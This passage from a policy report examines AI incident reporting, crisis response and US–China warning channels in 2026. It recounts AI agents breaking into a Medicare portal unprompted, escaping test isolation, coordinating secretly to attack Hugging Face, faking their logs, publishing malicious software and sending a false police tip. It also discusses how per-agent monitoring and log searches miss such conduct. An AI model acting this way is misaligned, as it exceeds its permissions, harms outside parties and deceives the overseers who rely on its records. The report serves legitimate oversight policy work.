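Somani and colleagues reached similar conclusions in July 2025 by studying one type of emergency, loss of control over AI. They recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also advised governments to improve the tracking of computing resources, consider mandatory reporting, and protect employees who raise concerns. Their advice to developers was to rehearse escalation procedures regularly and prepare fast, flexible containment measures.

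They warned that firewalls and malware detection may not be enough, and that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. In the case of the stray copy, one order to one company would be enough on Monday, but by Wednesday officials would need several companies to act, perhaps in several countries.

Britain began work on some of this more than a year later. On 12 October 2026 Narayan said that the NCSC, AISI and the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport would develop ways to respond to and contain incidents involving AI agents. The government does not appear to have published the resulting plan. Reporting by developers is still voluntary, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists weak protection for whistleblowers among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards.

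### The argument over an AI bill

The government promised in July 2024 to seek legislation covering the developers of the most powerful models. About 20 months later, it had produced neither a bill nor a consultation, according to Computer Weekly's opinion article *The upcoming King’s Speech* (2026). Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records that when a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether AISI would receive statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators were best placed to oversee most AI systems at the point of use. That approach works for software that screens job applicants, but not for a model under test inside its developer's own systems, because there is no point of use for a regulator to oversee.

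After the AI incidents of summer 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for an AI bill in September, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports. The government had recently rejected a "kill switch" for use in an emergency. A British order could disconnect a copy of a model in a British data centre, though it could not stop one running in Texas, so Mondaq is too pessimistic in arguing that a kill switch can work only with international agreement.

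The Labour MP Alex Sobel went further that month with a bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, to ban artificial superintelligence. The bill defines superintelligence as a system able to cause serious damage to national security because it can neutralise or get around human authorities. Officials might struggle to apply this definition before such a system existed, which is why the bill would also restrict its "precursors". Parliament scheduled a debate for 13 November, but the bill had little chance of becoming law without government support.

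In October, Narayan took a narrower route and proposed amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, objected in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes amendments from members of the Lords who wanted more. Lord Tarassenko sought to give AISI statutory powers, and Lord Birt sought to create a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government opposed.

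On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It wants a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training and tests, prohibit a model's deployment and suspend services, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Keeping the two separate would let developers continue to talk to AISI, as they can to CAISSI, without risking a penalty. But the regulator would need AISI's results to use its powers well, and once AISI shared them, developers might become as guarded with AISI as with the regulator. A legal duty to give AISI access would make its work less dependent on developers' goodwill.

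Burnham's statement of 30 November did not mention a frontier AI bill. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) instead promises to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, and notes that the Budget provided another £500 million for frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of public services. The bill would cover essential services, data centres and managed IT providers, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. If an escaped AI agent disrupted a water company, the water company would have a day to report the attack to the authorities, but the agent's developer could know the cause and have no obligation under the bill to report it, unless ministers add a duty for developers.

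## What the AI incidents of 2026 showed

Under the British bill, a developer that knows its agent broke into someone's system would have no duty to report it. Australia had already faced this problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government website without permission, and the government found out from an email in September. In July other OpenAI agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, which noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did.

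### An agent in the Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's universal health insurance scheme, Medicare, kept a website where researchers could look up aggregate figures on medical spending. OpenAI had asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models to research medical spending in Australia.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and text messages, which a minister released in November. The break-in happened between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States). The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then found a flaw in the Medicare portal that let it in without an account or password. It read parts of the program files and settings,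 obtained a list of files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or kept a way back in.

An OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare web portal, although nobody had told it to. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said it had found a way around the portal's blocks, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. The direct harm was slight, but a criminal could have used the same flaw, so Services Australia needed to know about it quickly.

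Three organisations could have noticed the agent's activity. OpenAI had the agent's records, Services Australia had its server logs, and the health institute's own systems had been the target of a failed attempt. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said in September that the agent's contact with the institute and two state bodies appeared "entirely normal". That is hard to reconcile with the later account of an attempt to reach non-public data. But public websites receive failed requests all the time, so one more would be unlikely to alarm anyone.

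The successful break-in is more worrying, because Services Australia missed it too. Albanese promised to examine why government systems had failed to detect it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). On 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary inquiry that the breach might never have been discovered without his company's email, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports.

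### Where the 84 days went

TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* gives the usual figure of 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email notifying Australia. That figure uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. In Australian time, the gap was just under 83 days. For about the first 54 days OpenAI did not know what its agent had done, and for the remaining 29 it knew but did not tell Australia.

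The first period ended because of the attack on Hugging Face. Afterward, OpenAI began searching billions of past training and evaluation runs for agents that had misbehaved, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. OpenAI might have found the June breach much later, or not at all, if Hugging Face had not caught a different group of agents in July.

OpenAI said it spent the second period "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Kwon told the inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more before contacting those affected, and had since learned that sharing partial information was better. Some checking was reasonable, especially as OpenAI has now notified more than 100 organisations of such incidents. But Services Australia's staff confirmed the flaw within two working days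 of starting to test for it, so validation alone does not explain a month's silence.

OpenAI may also have missed an easier chance to disclose the breach. Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. This detail needs some caution because HeadTopics uses AI to help compile other outlets' reports. It also does not show that Altman knew of the breach at the time.

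OpenAI's warning email reached Services Australia's public inbox for reporting security flaws at 2.42 a.m. on Thursday 10 September. Staff saw it on Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours later, and started testing the claim on Monday. On Tuesday, more than five days after the email arrived, they confirmed the flaw, told the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline.

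The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the intrusion on Saturday 19 September, nine days after the email. That afternoon a minister's aide asked Services Australia's head of cybersecurity whether he had involved the institute. He had not, because his team had concentrated on the intrusion. The agency had treated the email as a routine bug report, and a legal deadline for OpenAI would not have changed that.

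### Australia's response

The government announced the breach on 24 September and began a rapid review the same day, led by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* covered what AI companies should have to report and when, how agencies should pass warnings to each other, and whether existing offences and penalties were adequate.

Parliament's committee on AI had begun its own inquiry in August. On 12 October it advised Albanese to place independent experts inside leading AI companies, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training those models in Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory incident reporting, and Anthropic added that it would already notify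 Australia within days.

On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the rapid review's recommendations. Albanese said they included mandatory reporting by AI companies, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes weaker wording, a recommendation that the government "consider" such reporting. The government went further and promised legislation, but does not plan to introduce it in parliament until 2027.

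Under the planned law, frontier AI companies would have to secure their models throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, publish safety frameworks, report incidents "rapidly" and keep up with new standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties, and the AI Safety Institute would assess models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the government has not yet defined an incident, said how fast "rapidly" is or decided which companies the law will cover. The missing definition of an incident matters most, because a definition based on serious harm would exclude the Medicare breach, which Albanese called minor.

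The government is also considering making it a criminal offence for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm that its model then causes. Prosecutors would not have to show that anyone at the company intended a break-in. OpenAI does not face prosecution over the Medicare breach. The Australian Federal Police said that nobody had formally reported a crime and that it had not opened an investigation, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

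Heavy penalties could make companies slower to admit what they find. The parliamentary committee's final report therefore recommends barring regulators from basing penalties on what companies must disclose about possible unauthorised activity, as Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. This is a sensible compromise if regulators can still penalise companies for reporting late. Otherwise a company could wait a month, as OpenAI did, and still claim the protection.

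The government has not published the review itself, so outsiders cannot judge how well it has diagnosed its own failures. Marles said the review showed that Australia had "really good" cybersecurity protections. That may be true of the agencies that oversee cybersecurity, but it is an odd conclusion, because the government discovered the breach only when the intruder's developer wrote to it.

Australia also has not finished planning for AI crises. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 relies on the general crisis management framework, which gives each type of hazard a lead minister and a plan. *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (The Strategist, February 2026) argued that officials would treat AI emergencies as cyber incidents, which the framework defines by damage to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems or data. Like cyber plans elsewhere, that definition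 does not cover an AI system giving advice on making biological weapons. The article called for a separate plan that would introduce AI developers and data centre operators to emergency officials in advance and settle who could authorise measures such as pausing a service.

The Medicare breach fits the cyber definition well enough, since the agent read non-public files and created a file of its own. But the cyber response process still left out the AI specialists for nine days, which partly supports The Strategist's argument. The rapid review was meant to inform changes to crisis management, and its recommendations include clearer rules for agencies on when to escalate an incident. The government does not appear to have published a dedicated AI crisis plan.

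### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their isolated environment and into the systems that run Hugging Face's live service. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and moved to contain them, according to its August technical report. Only OpenAI had the records that could connect the break-in to a particular test.

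METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, investigated independently and reported on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring worked, more than to steal the answers.

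The motive is the least certain of these findings, because METR had to infer it from the behaviour and recorded reasoning of agents that had also faked parts of their logs. The scale is more informative, because a developer that watched each agent separately could have seen thousands of harmless-looking messages and missed that hundreds of agents were working together. The faked logs are a reason to compare the developer's records with the victim's, which may be harder for the agents to alter.

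OpenAI traced the attack on 20 July and filed a serious incident report with the EU's AI Office that day or later. California's emergency office decided that state law did not require a report. No authority appears to have ordered OpenAI to stop anything. On 18 August the company announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. After another agent got past network restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause most work in which its most capable models used tools. Anthropic also suspended some tests and training over the summer.

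These pauses were substantial, and OpenAI could impose them without waiting for a court or regulator. But OpenAI also decided what each pause covered and when the danger had passed. If it had judged the risk differently, no agency described so far would have had a clear and tested power to keep training stopped.

### How long other developers took

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had breached three outside organisations in tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. According to TechRadar, Anthropic had told the models that they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the internet. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 outside systems.

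A separate Anthropic model sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and the company did not notice for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Meta has also disclosed incidents, but TechRadar, which reports these delays, gives no dates for Meta's incidents. A dash in the table means that the reported statements give no date for that interval.

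| Case | Date of event | Until the developer knew | Until those affected knew | Until the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | 54 days | 83 days | 97 days |
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Up to 9 days | Up to 5 days | Up to 5 days |
| Anthropic, three organisations | From April | — | — | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic, false police tip | 18 July | 72 days | — | — |
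| Google, three companies | May | About 4 months to confirm | — | — |

Hugging Face is the clear exception, and the only case in the table in which the victim is known to have raised the alarm. An attack by hundreds of agents is easier to notice than one agent reading a few files, so the comparison is weak evidence of how good Hugging Face's defences were. But it does suggest that a quiet intrusion can go unnoticed for months when the developer is the only one likely to recognise it.

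### The Medicare breach under EU and state law

The EU's rules would probably not have required OpenAI to report the breach. It caused none of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, and it affected an Australian server. The agent was an internal model, so OpenAI could have argued that the Act did not yet apply. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but a "low impact" intrusion into a statistics site might not qualify.

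The American state laws fit even less well. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. California's deception clause covers a model that deceives its own developer, but this agent got around the defences of somebody else's website. New York's and Illinois's laws had not taken effect, and both also require a critical safety incident. The dates below assume that each law applied and that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August.

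| Law | Would it have covered the breach? | When the clock would have started | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Probably not | When OpenAI knew that its model was involved, 12 August | 17 August, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| California, SB 53 | Almost certainly not | On discovery, 12 August | 27 August |
| New York, RAISE Act | Almost certainly not | When OpenAI determined that an incident had occurred | 15 August at the earliest |
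| Illinois, SB 315 | Almost certainly not | 12 August, if discovery starts it | 15 August |

These dates are all at least two weeks before OpenAI's email. In New York, though, OpenAI could have said in September that it was still "validating" and had not yet determined anything. The deadlines would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had nothing to report because it had not looked. The reports would also have gone to offices in Brussels, Sacramento, New York or Illinois, and Services Australia would have depended on someone there to pass on the warning.

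### Reporting an event that weakens a safety claim

Ortega (2025), in *AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes giving developers 24 hours to report any event that weakens a claim in their national security case, whether or not the event caused harm. The paper shows how a developer could divide a broad claim, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber threat, into narrower claims backed by evidence. One such claim is that the model cannot help a technically skilled person who is not a security expert to find and exploit flaws in a realistic setting.

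The Medicare agent found and exploited a flaw in a real government server without human help. That is fairly strong evidence against the example claim, and even stronger evidence against any claim that the model stays within its permissions. Whether the agent saw a patient's records would not matter. OpenAI would have had to report by 13 August, four weeks before it sent its email.

However, the scheme as written would not have applied, because it covers only models in public use and this one was internal. The incidents of 2026 are a good reason to extend it to internal models, since so many happened during training or testing.

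The scheme is based on the American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research, which also count near misses or early signs of harm as incidents. One problem, which is smaller in those sectors, is that the developer writes the claims, and a vague claim is hard to weaken. After one break-in, a developer could also drop the claim that its agents never break in, so a second break-in might not weaken any claim. The agency would need the power to reject a case whose claims are too few or too vague. Australia's review takes a simpler approach and names "misaligned behaviour" itself as something companies might have to report.

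### Incidents that nobody has found

The known cases don't reliably show how often such incidents happen. The Mitiga founder who counted about 30 disclosed cases thinks the true number is probably above 80. California's lawsuit gives a similar figure for OpenAI alone, but the two totals count different things, so one can't be used to confirm the other. Both also depend on what the companies have noticed.

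The table of delays is also biased, because it includes only incidents discovered by December 2026. An incident from July appears only if it was found within five months, and one that takes a year to find is missing. The typical delay is therefore probably longer than the table suggests. The undiscovered incidents may be milder on average, since victims are more likely to notice serious damage, but stolen data can do serious harm without disrupting anything.

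A developer's search that finds nothing offers some reassurance, depending on how thorough the search was. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. The week before the hearing, OpenAI said that it was using its own AI models and about 7,000 processors to search some 50 petabytes of records, which cost more than US$500,000 a day. Even a search that large can miss an intrusion if the agent falsified its log or if the reviewing model misclassifies a break-in as ordinary research.

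Comparing two independent searches would give a rough estimate of how many break-ins both had missed. Suppose developers found 80 break-ins in their own records, and the affected organisations, searching without the developers' list, found 20, including 16 that the developers had also found. The developers would then have found 80 percent of the victims' cases. If they had found the same share of all cases, the true total would be about 100. The two searches together found 84, so about 16 would remain undiscovered. This estimate would probably be too low, because the same quiet intrusions would tend to escape both searches.

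Governments could start by having a sample of their own agencies search their logs for the same months before seeing any developer's list. They would need to act quickly because some logs are deleted on a schedule. When Services Australia was checking its logs on 18 September, an organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days had already lost its record of 19 June.

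## Warning other countries about AI incidents

OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach by writing to a public inbox for bug reports. The United States and Australia are allies, so Australian officials had little reason to suspect a deliberate American attack. A Chinese port or hospital that found an American AI agent on its servers would have much more reason to suspect one. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents.

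### What the two governments agreed

American and Chinese officials first held high-level talks on the dangers of AI in Woodside, California, in 2023. A follow-up meeting in Switzerland the next year went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), which is based on interviews with four people who attended, reports that the Chinese delegation treated runaway AI as almost theoretical and soon turned to American export controls. The two countries still agreed in November 2024 to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Interest in an emergency channel revived only in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos alarmed both governments.

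The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on 20 September. The talks left out chip export controls, which had derailed the Swiss meeting, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of that month's trade consultations.

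The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, at the end of Xi's state visit, and China published its own account a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the new link a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says the channel is for "AI incidents". The White House expected the next exchange "by November" and China "in November".

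The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term SI instead of AI, according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (Khaleej Times, 2026). China's list of outcomes does not mention this. The difference is probably harmless, because American agencies use SI for ordinary AI systems, but an official who receives an urgent message about an "SI incident" needs to know what the term covers. Neither account defines an incident or names an office that would send or receive a warning.

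### Whether the November exchange took place

The channel was still unfinished on 10 November, when Bessent said the two countries "are establishing" it so that either could promptly warn the other about serious incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

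Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, The Straits Times). The Chinese summary of the meeting included a promise of closer cooperation on AI (*Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, The Straits Times). Neither the agreement nor the promise specifies whom officials should call when an AI agent escapes.

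The leaders' meeting does not seem to have counted as the promised exchange. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) gave the date as 27 November but cited no official source. It is unclear whether the dialogue took place, and neither government appears to have announced a result.

Neither government appears to have used the channel, which may not be working at all. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements had not revealed who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Bessent and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, led the first round of the dialogue. Both can reach their presidents quickly, which would help in a grave crisis, but their trade teams are unlikely to have anyone who can read an agent's logs in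 the middle of the night.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may be close to the most the two governments can agree on. He may be right about larger agreements, but exchanging duty officers' names and telephone numbers would require much less of either government.

### The 1986 nuclear accident convention

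The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours when a reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later, and Moscow acknowledged the accident that evening. Governments negotiated the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident within five months, and it took effect in October 1986. The United States and China are parties to it.

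The convention covers a list of facilities and activities, including reactors, fuel plants, waste stores and the transport of nuclear fuel. A state must give notice when an accident involving one of them releases radioactive material, or is likely to, if the release has crossed or could cross a border and could be significant for another country's radiological safety. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt. It does not cover accidents with nuclear weapons, though states may report them voluntarily.

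The state must notify the countries that may be affected "forthwith", either directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The first notice gives the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state then supplies further details as they become available:

- the facility involved and the assumed or established cause
- the likely course of the accident and the general character of the release
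- weather conditions and radiation measurements
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site

The word "assumed" lets a government send a warning before it has finished investigating. OpenAI spent 29 days checking the facts of the Medicare breach before it wrote to Australia. Under a rule like the convention's, OpenAI could have sent a short notice on the first day and corrected it later.

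The convention's record is mixed, and it provides no penalty for countries that fail to report an accident. Japan sent information to the IAEA after the Fukushima accident in 2011, but South Korea complained that Japan had not warned it before the plant's operator released mildly radioactive water into the sea. In autumn 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal. The amounts were too small to endanger Europeans, but no country reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals in Russia, but the Russian authorities denied that an accident there had caused it.

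A government that hides a large radioactive release has to expect that its neighbours will measure it. But the victim of an AI agent may see only a strange login from a rented server, so a government that says nothing has a fair chance of never being linked to the incident. An AI version of the nuclear convention would therefore probably have a worse record than the original, unless governments also got better at tracing agents.

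### What the channel still has to settle

| Question | Nuclear convention | US–China channel, on public information |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning? | An accident that may spread significant radiation to another country | "Serious incidents", not defined |
| Who receives it? | A contact point named by each state, and the IAEA at any hour | Not announced |
| How soon? | "Forthwith" | "Promptly", according to Bessent |
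| What protects sensitive information? | The sender can provide it in confidence | Not announced |
| How can the receiver tell an accident from an attack? | The sender states the assumed or known cause | Not announced |

Experts disagree about which incidents would lead the US and China to use their planned AI incident channel. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Medicare breach would fit Triolo's description but not Chan's.

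Triolo's test could produce too many alerts, given that OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. Chan's would often produce them too late. The two governments could instead agree on a list of sensitive targets, such as hospitals, power grids and government networks, and report any unauthorised entry into them by an agent, even if it did no damage. They could also report any agent that its developer had failed to stop.

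Triolo suggests using dedicated technical staff as the contact, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. CAISSI and China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, are plausible candidates. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, adds that an incident affecting nuclear command or similarly critical infrastructure should quickly reach both leaders. The channel would then need technical staff to handle most warnings and a way to get the most serious ones to political leaders. Both need rehearsal. In 2008 Slovenia reported a leak at its Krško nuclear plant on the wrong form, and Austria at first thought the report was part of an exercise.

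A contact point for AI incidents is useless if nobody answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The governments could reduce this risk by agreeing that their technical desks will acknowledge every message, even when political relations are bad.

### Getting the information in time

A deadline for governments to warn other countries helps only if companies report incidents to their governments first. *美中AI安全沟通渠道须具备什么要素* (李其 and 赫德林, 2026) argues that frontier companies in the United States and China do not currently provide the information that a safety channel between the two countries would carry. Two US federal bills that would require some reporting, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. The Super Intelligence Force is working on a way for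 companies to report incidents to the government, but it is not a regulator and cannot enforce its recommendations.

China's four-hour deadline for reporting certain cybersecurity incidents applies to network operators in China. The Chinese government might therefore learn quickly that an American AI agent had entered a Chinese hospital's network. It might learn much more slowly that a Chinese agent had entered an American hospital's network, which is the case in which China would have to warn the United States.

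*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that China and the United States settle which incidents to report, how soon, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. These are the right questions, but the last will be the hardest to settle because neither government is likely to accept a penalty imposed by the other.

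In the same article, the California state senator Jerry McNerney suggests that his state could start cooperating with China before Washington does. California receives incident reports that the federal government has no general right to demand. But SB 53 provides for sharing them only with American authorities, so California could exchange testing methods with China more easily than warnings.

### Telling an accident from an attack

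Suppose the freight company in the earlier example is in Shanghai. On Friday night in California, the developer's engineers discover that their agent has logged in to the company's server. It is Saturday afternoon in China, and the company's security staff have just noticed an intruder using an American address. An American official sends a notice saying that the intruder is an AI agent from a test, that nobody told it to go there and that the developer has stopped it.

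The Chinese side cannot check what the agent's instructions were, but it can check a list of the accounts the agent used, the files it opened and the times of each action against the server's logs. If the list includes a stolen account that the company had not found, the notice becomes much more believable, because a spy who revealed the account would lose a way back in. It would not be proof, since an intelligence agency might give up one route to protect another. A notice that arrives before the victim has detected anything is even more convincing, so a short deadline helps the sender's credibility as well as the victim's defences.

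The need to protect information causes most difficulty here. The agent's full records might show that it acted on its own, but they might also reveal how the developer tests its models or describe an unpatched software flaw. A government that shared such a flaw could give its rival a means of attack. Triolo expects that whether the channel lasts through tense periods will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

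The first notice could therefore contain only what the victim needs to find and remove the agent. Computer emergency teams already mark their messages with colours that show how widely recipients may share them, and the two governments could adopt the same system. This system relies on the recipient's good faith, so officials would still hold back their most valuable secrets.

If the intrusion had reached a military network, a technical notice might not have been enough. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, an AFP explainer, cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how the US or Chinese government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the two militaries agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. If the memorandum covers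 AI, it could give them a second way to provide that assurance.

### What the multilateral bodies can do

The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies, published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025. It lists 29 kinds of information that a report can contain, seven of which are mandatory for anyone using the framework. The OECD also defines an AI "hazard" as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, so near misses can be recorded too. Its public monitor collects cases largely from news reports, so incidents usually appear there only after journalists have covered them.

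The OECD's vocabulary could still help Washington and Beijing. China is not an OECD member, but the World Internet Conference defines an AI incident very similarly, as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes harm such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. Both definitions require harm to have occurred, so for early warning the two governments would also need to adopt something like the OECD's term "hazard", which covers events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

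The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government testing bodies, including those of the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU. Its members run joint tests and compare methods, which should help countries trust each other's findings. Their staff know one another and could call each other about an incident, but the network was not set up to send warnings, and China is not a founding member.

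The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 experts who review existing research and write an annual report. They could identify a danger that several countries had missed, but not in time to stop an AI agent that has already escaped human control.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization as a global body, and 29 countries signed up to it in July 2026. The United States does not appear to have joined. The organisation does not appear to operate an incident desk, though it could eventually run a shared contact list or joint exercises. The chair's statement from that month's World AI Conference discussed crisis management, but it does not bind the governments that attended.

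None of the four bodies therefore seems able to pass on an urgent AI warning today. The best existing route for a warning about an intrusion is probably between national computer emergency teams, which already exchange technical warnings across borders and could, for example, tell a hospital in Shanghai which login to block. An American official who wanted to warn China about a model that helps people grow pathogens would probably have to start with an embassy or He Lifeng's office.

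## How countries compare

China, the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have all promised to keep advanced AI safe, but they have made different parts of that promise legally binding. The table includes only arrangements written for AI. These governments also have general laws, for example on cyberattacks or public emergencies, that could apply to some AI incidents.

| | Rules | Technical monitoring | Early warning | Emergency response |
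|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Binding for public services | Binding for content; voluntary for dangerous capabilities | Voluntary, except where general cybersecurity rules apply | Binding on officials; voluntary for companies |
| EU | Binding | Binding on developers | Binding, mostly after harm | Binding orders to developers; no AI response team |
| US, federal | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
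| US, three states | Binding | Binding on developers; no state testing | Binding, mostly after harm | Absent |
| UK | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent; a plan is in preparation |

In the row for the three states, only California's duties are in force before 1 January 2027.

Two entries marked "binding" can refer to very different requirements. China's compulsory checks mostly concern what chatbots say, while California requires developers to follow frameworks they wrote themselves. Sam Daws of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative sees "a high degree of similarity" between EU, American and Chinese legislation on testing, safe deployment and monitoring, according to an article from the World Internet Conference (2026). These laws do cover similar subjects, but they differ much more in what a company risks by ignoring them.

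### Laws without testers, testers without laws

The EU and the American states set legal duties for developers before they had enough people to check compliance, and they are still short of them. The EU's AI Office has the power to test models itself, but it took months to get access to Anthropic's Mythos. California receives summaries of developers' own risk assessments but has no testing institute to check them.

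Britain and the US federal government began with testing. Their institutes examine models before release but cannot block the release. In China, the power to require tests depends on the subject. The internet regulator can demand tests for illegal content, but the institutes that test for biological weapons or self-replication risks rely on public models and developers who cooperate voluntarily.

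There is a fair case for recruiting the testers first, because a team that can recognise a dangerous model takes years to build, while a parliament can pass an emergency law within days. But an emergency law is likely to be bad, and until it passes, the testers have access only as long as companies and foreign governments allow it. The US government, for example, blocked Britain's AISI from new American models. If a country starts with legal duties instead, companies can get used to sending in reports that nobody is able to question.

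### Who could order an agent stopped

Suppose the developer in the freight-company example refuses to end its test on Friday night, while its agent is still logged in to the freight company's server. In the EU, the Commission could demand that the developer restrict the model, but it might first have to establish that the AI Act covers a model that is not yet on the market. In California, the Attorney General would have to go to court. US federal and UK officials have no power written for such a case.

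China's internet regulator has clear powers only over services open to the public, and this agent is not one. A Chinese company would probably still comply if the regulator phoned with a request, because the regulator decides whether the company's next product can launch. The written rules may therefore understate what Chinese officials could do that night, but outsiders cannot check this in advance.

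Most of governments' existing powers, such as refusing to register a service or withdrawing a model from the market, apply to products and are poorly suited to an agent that is being tested.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

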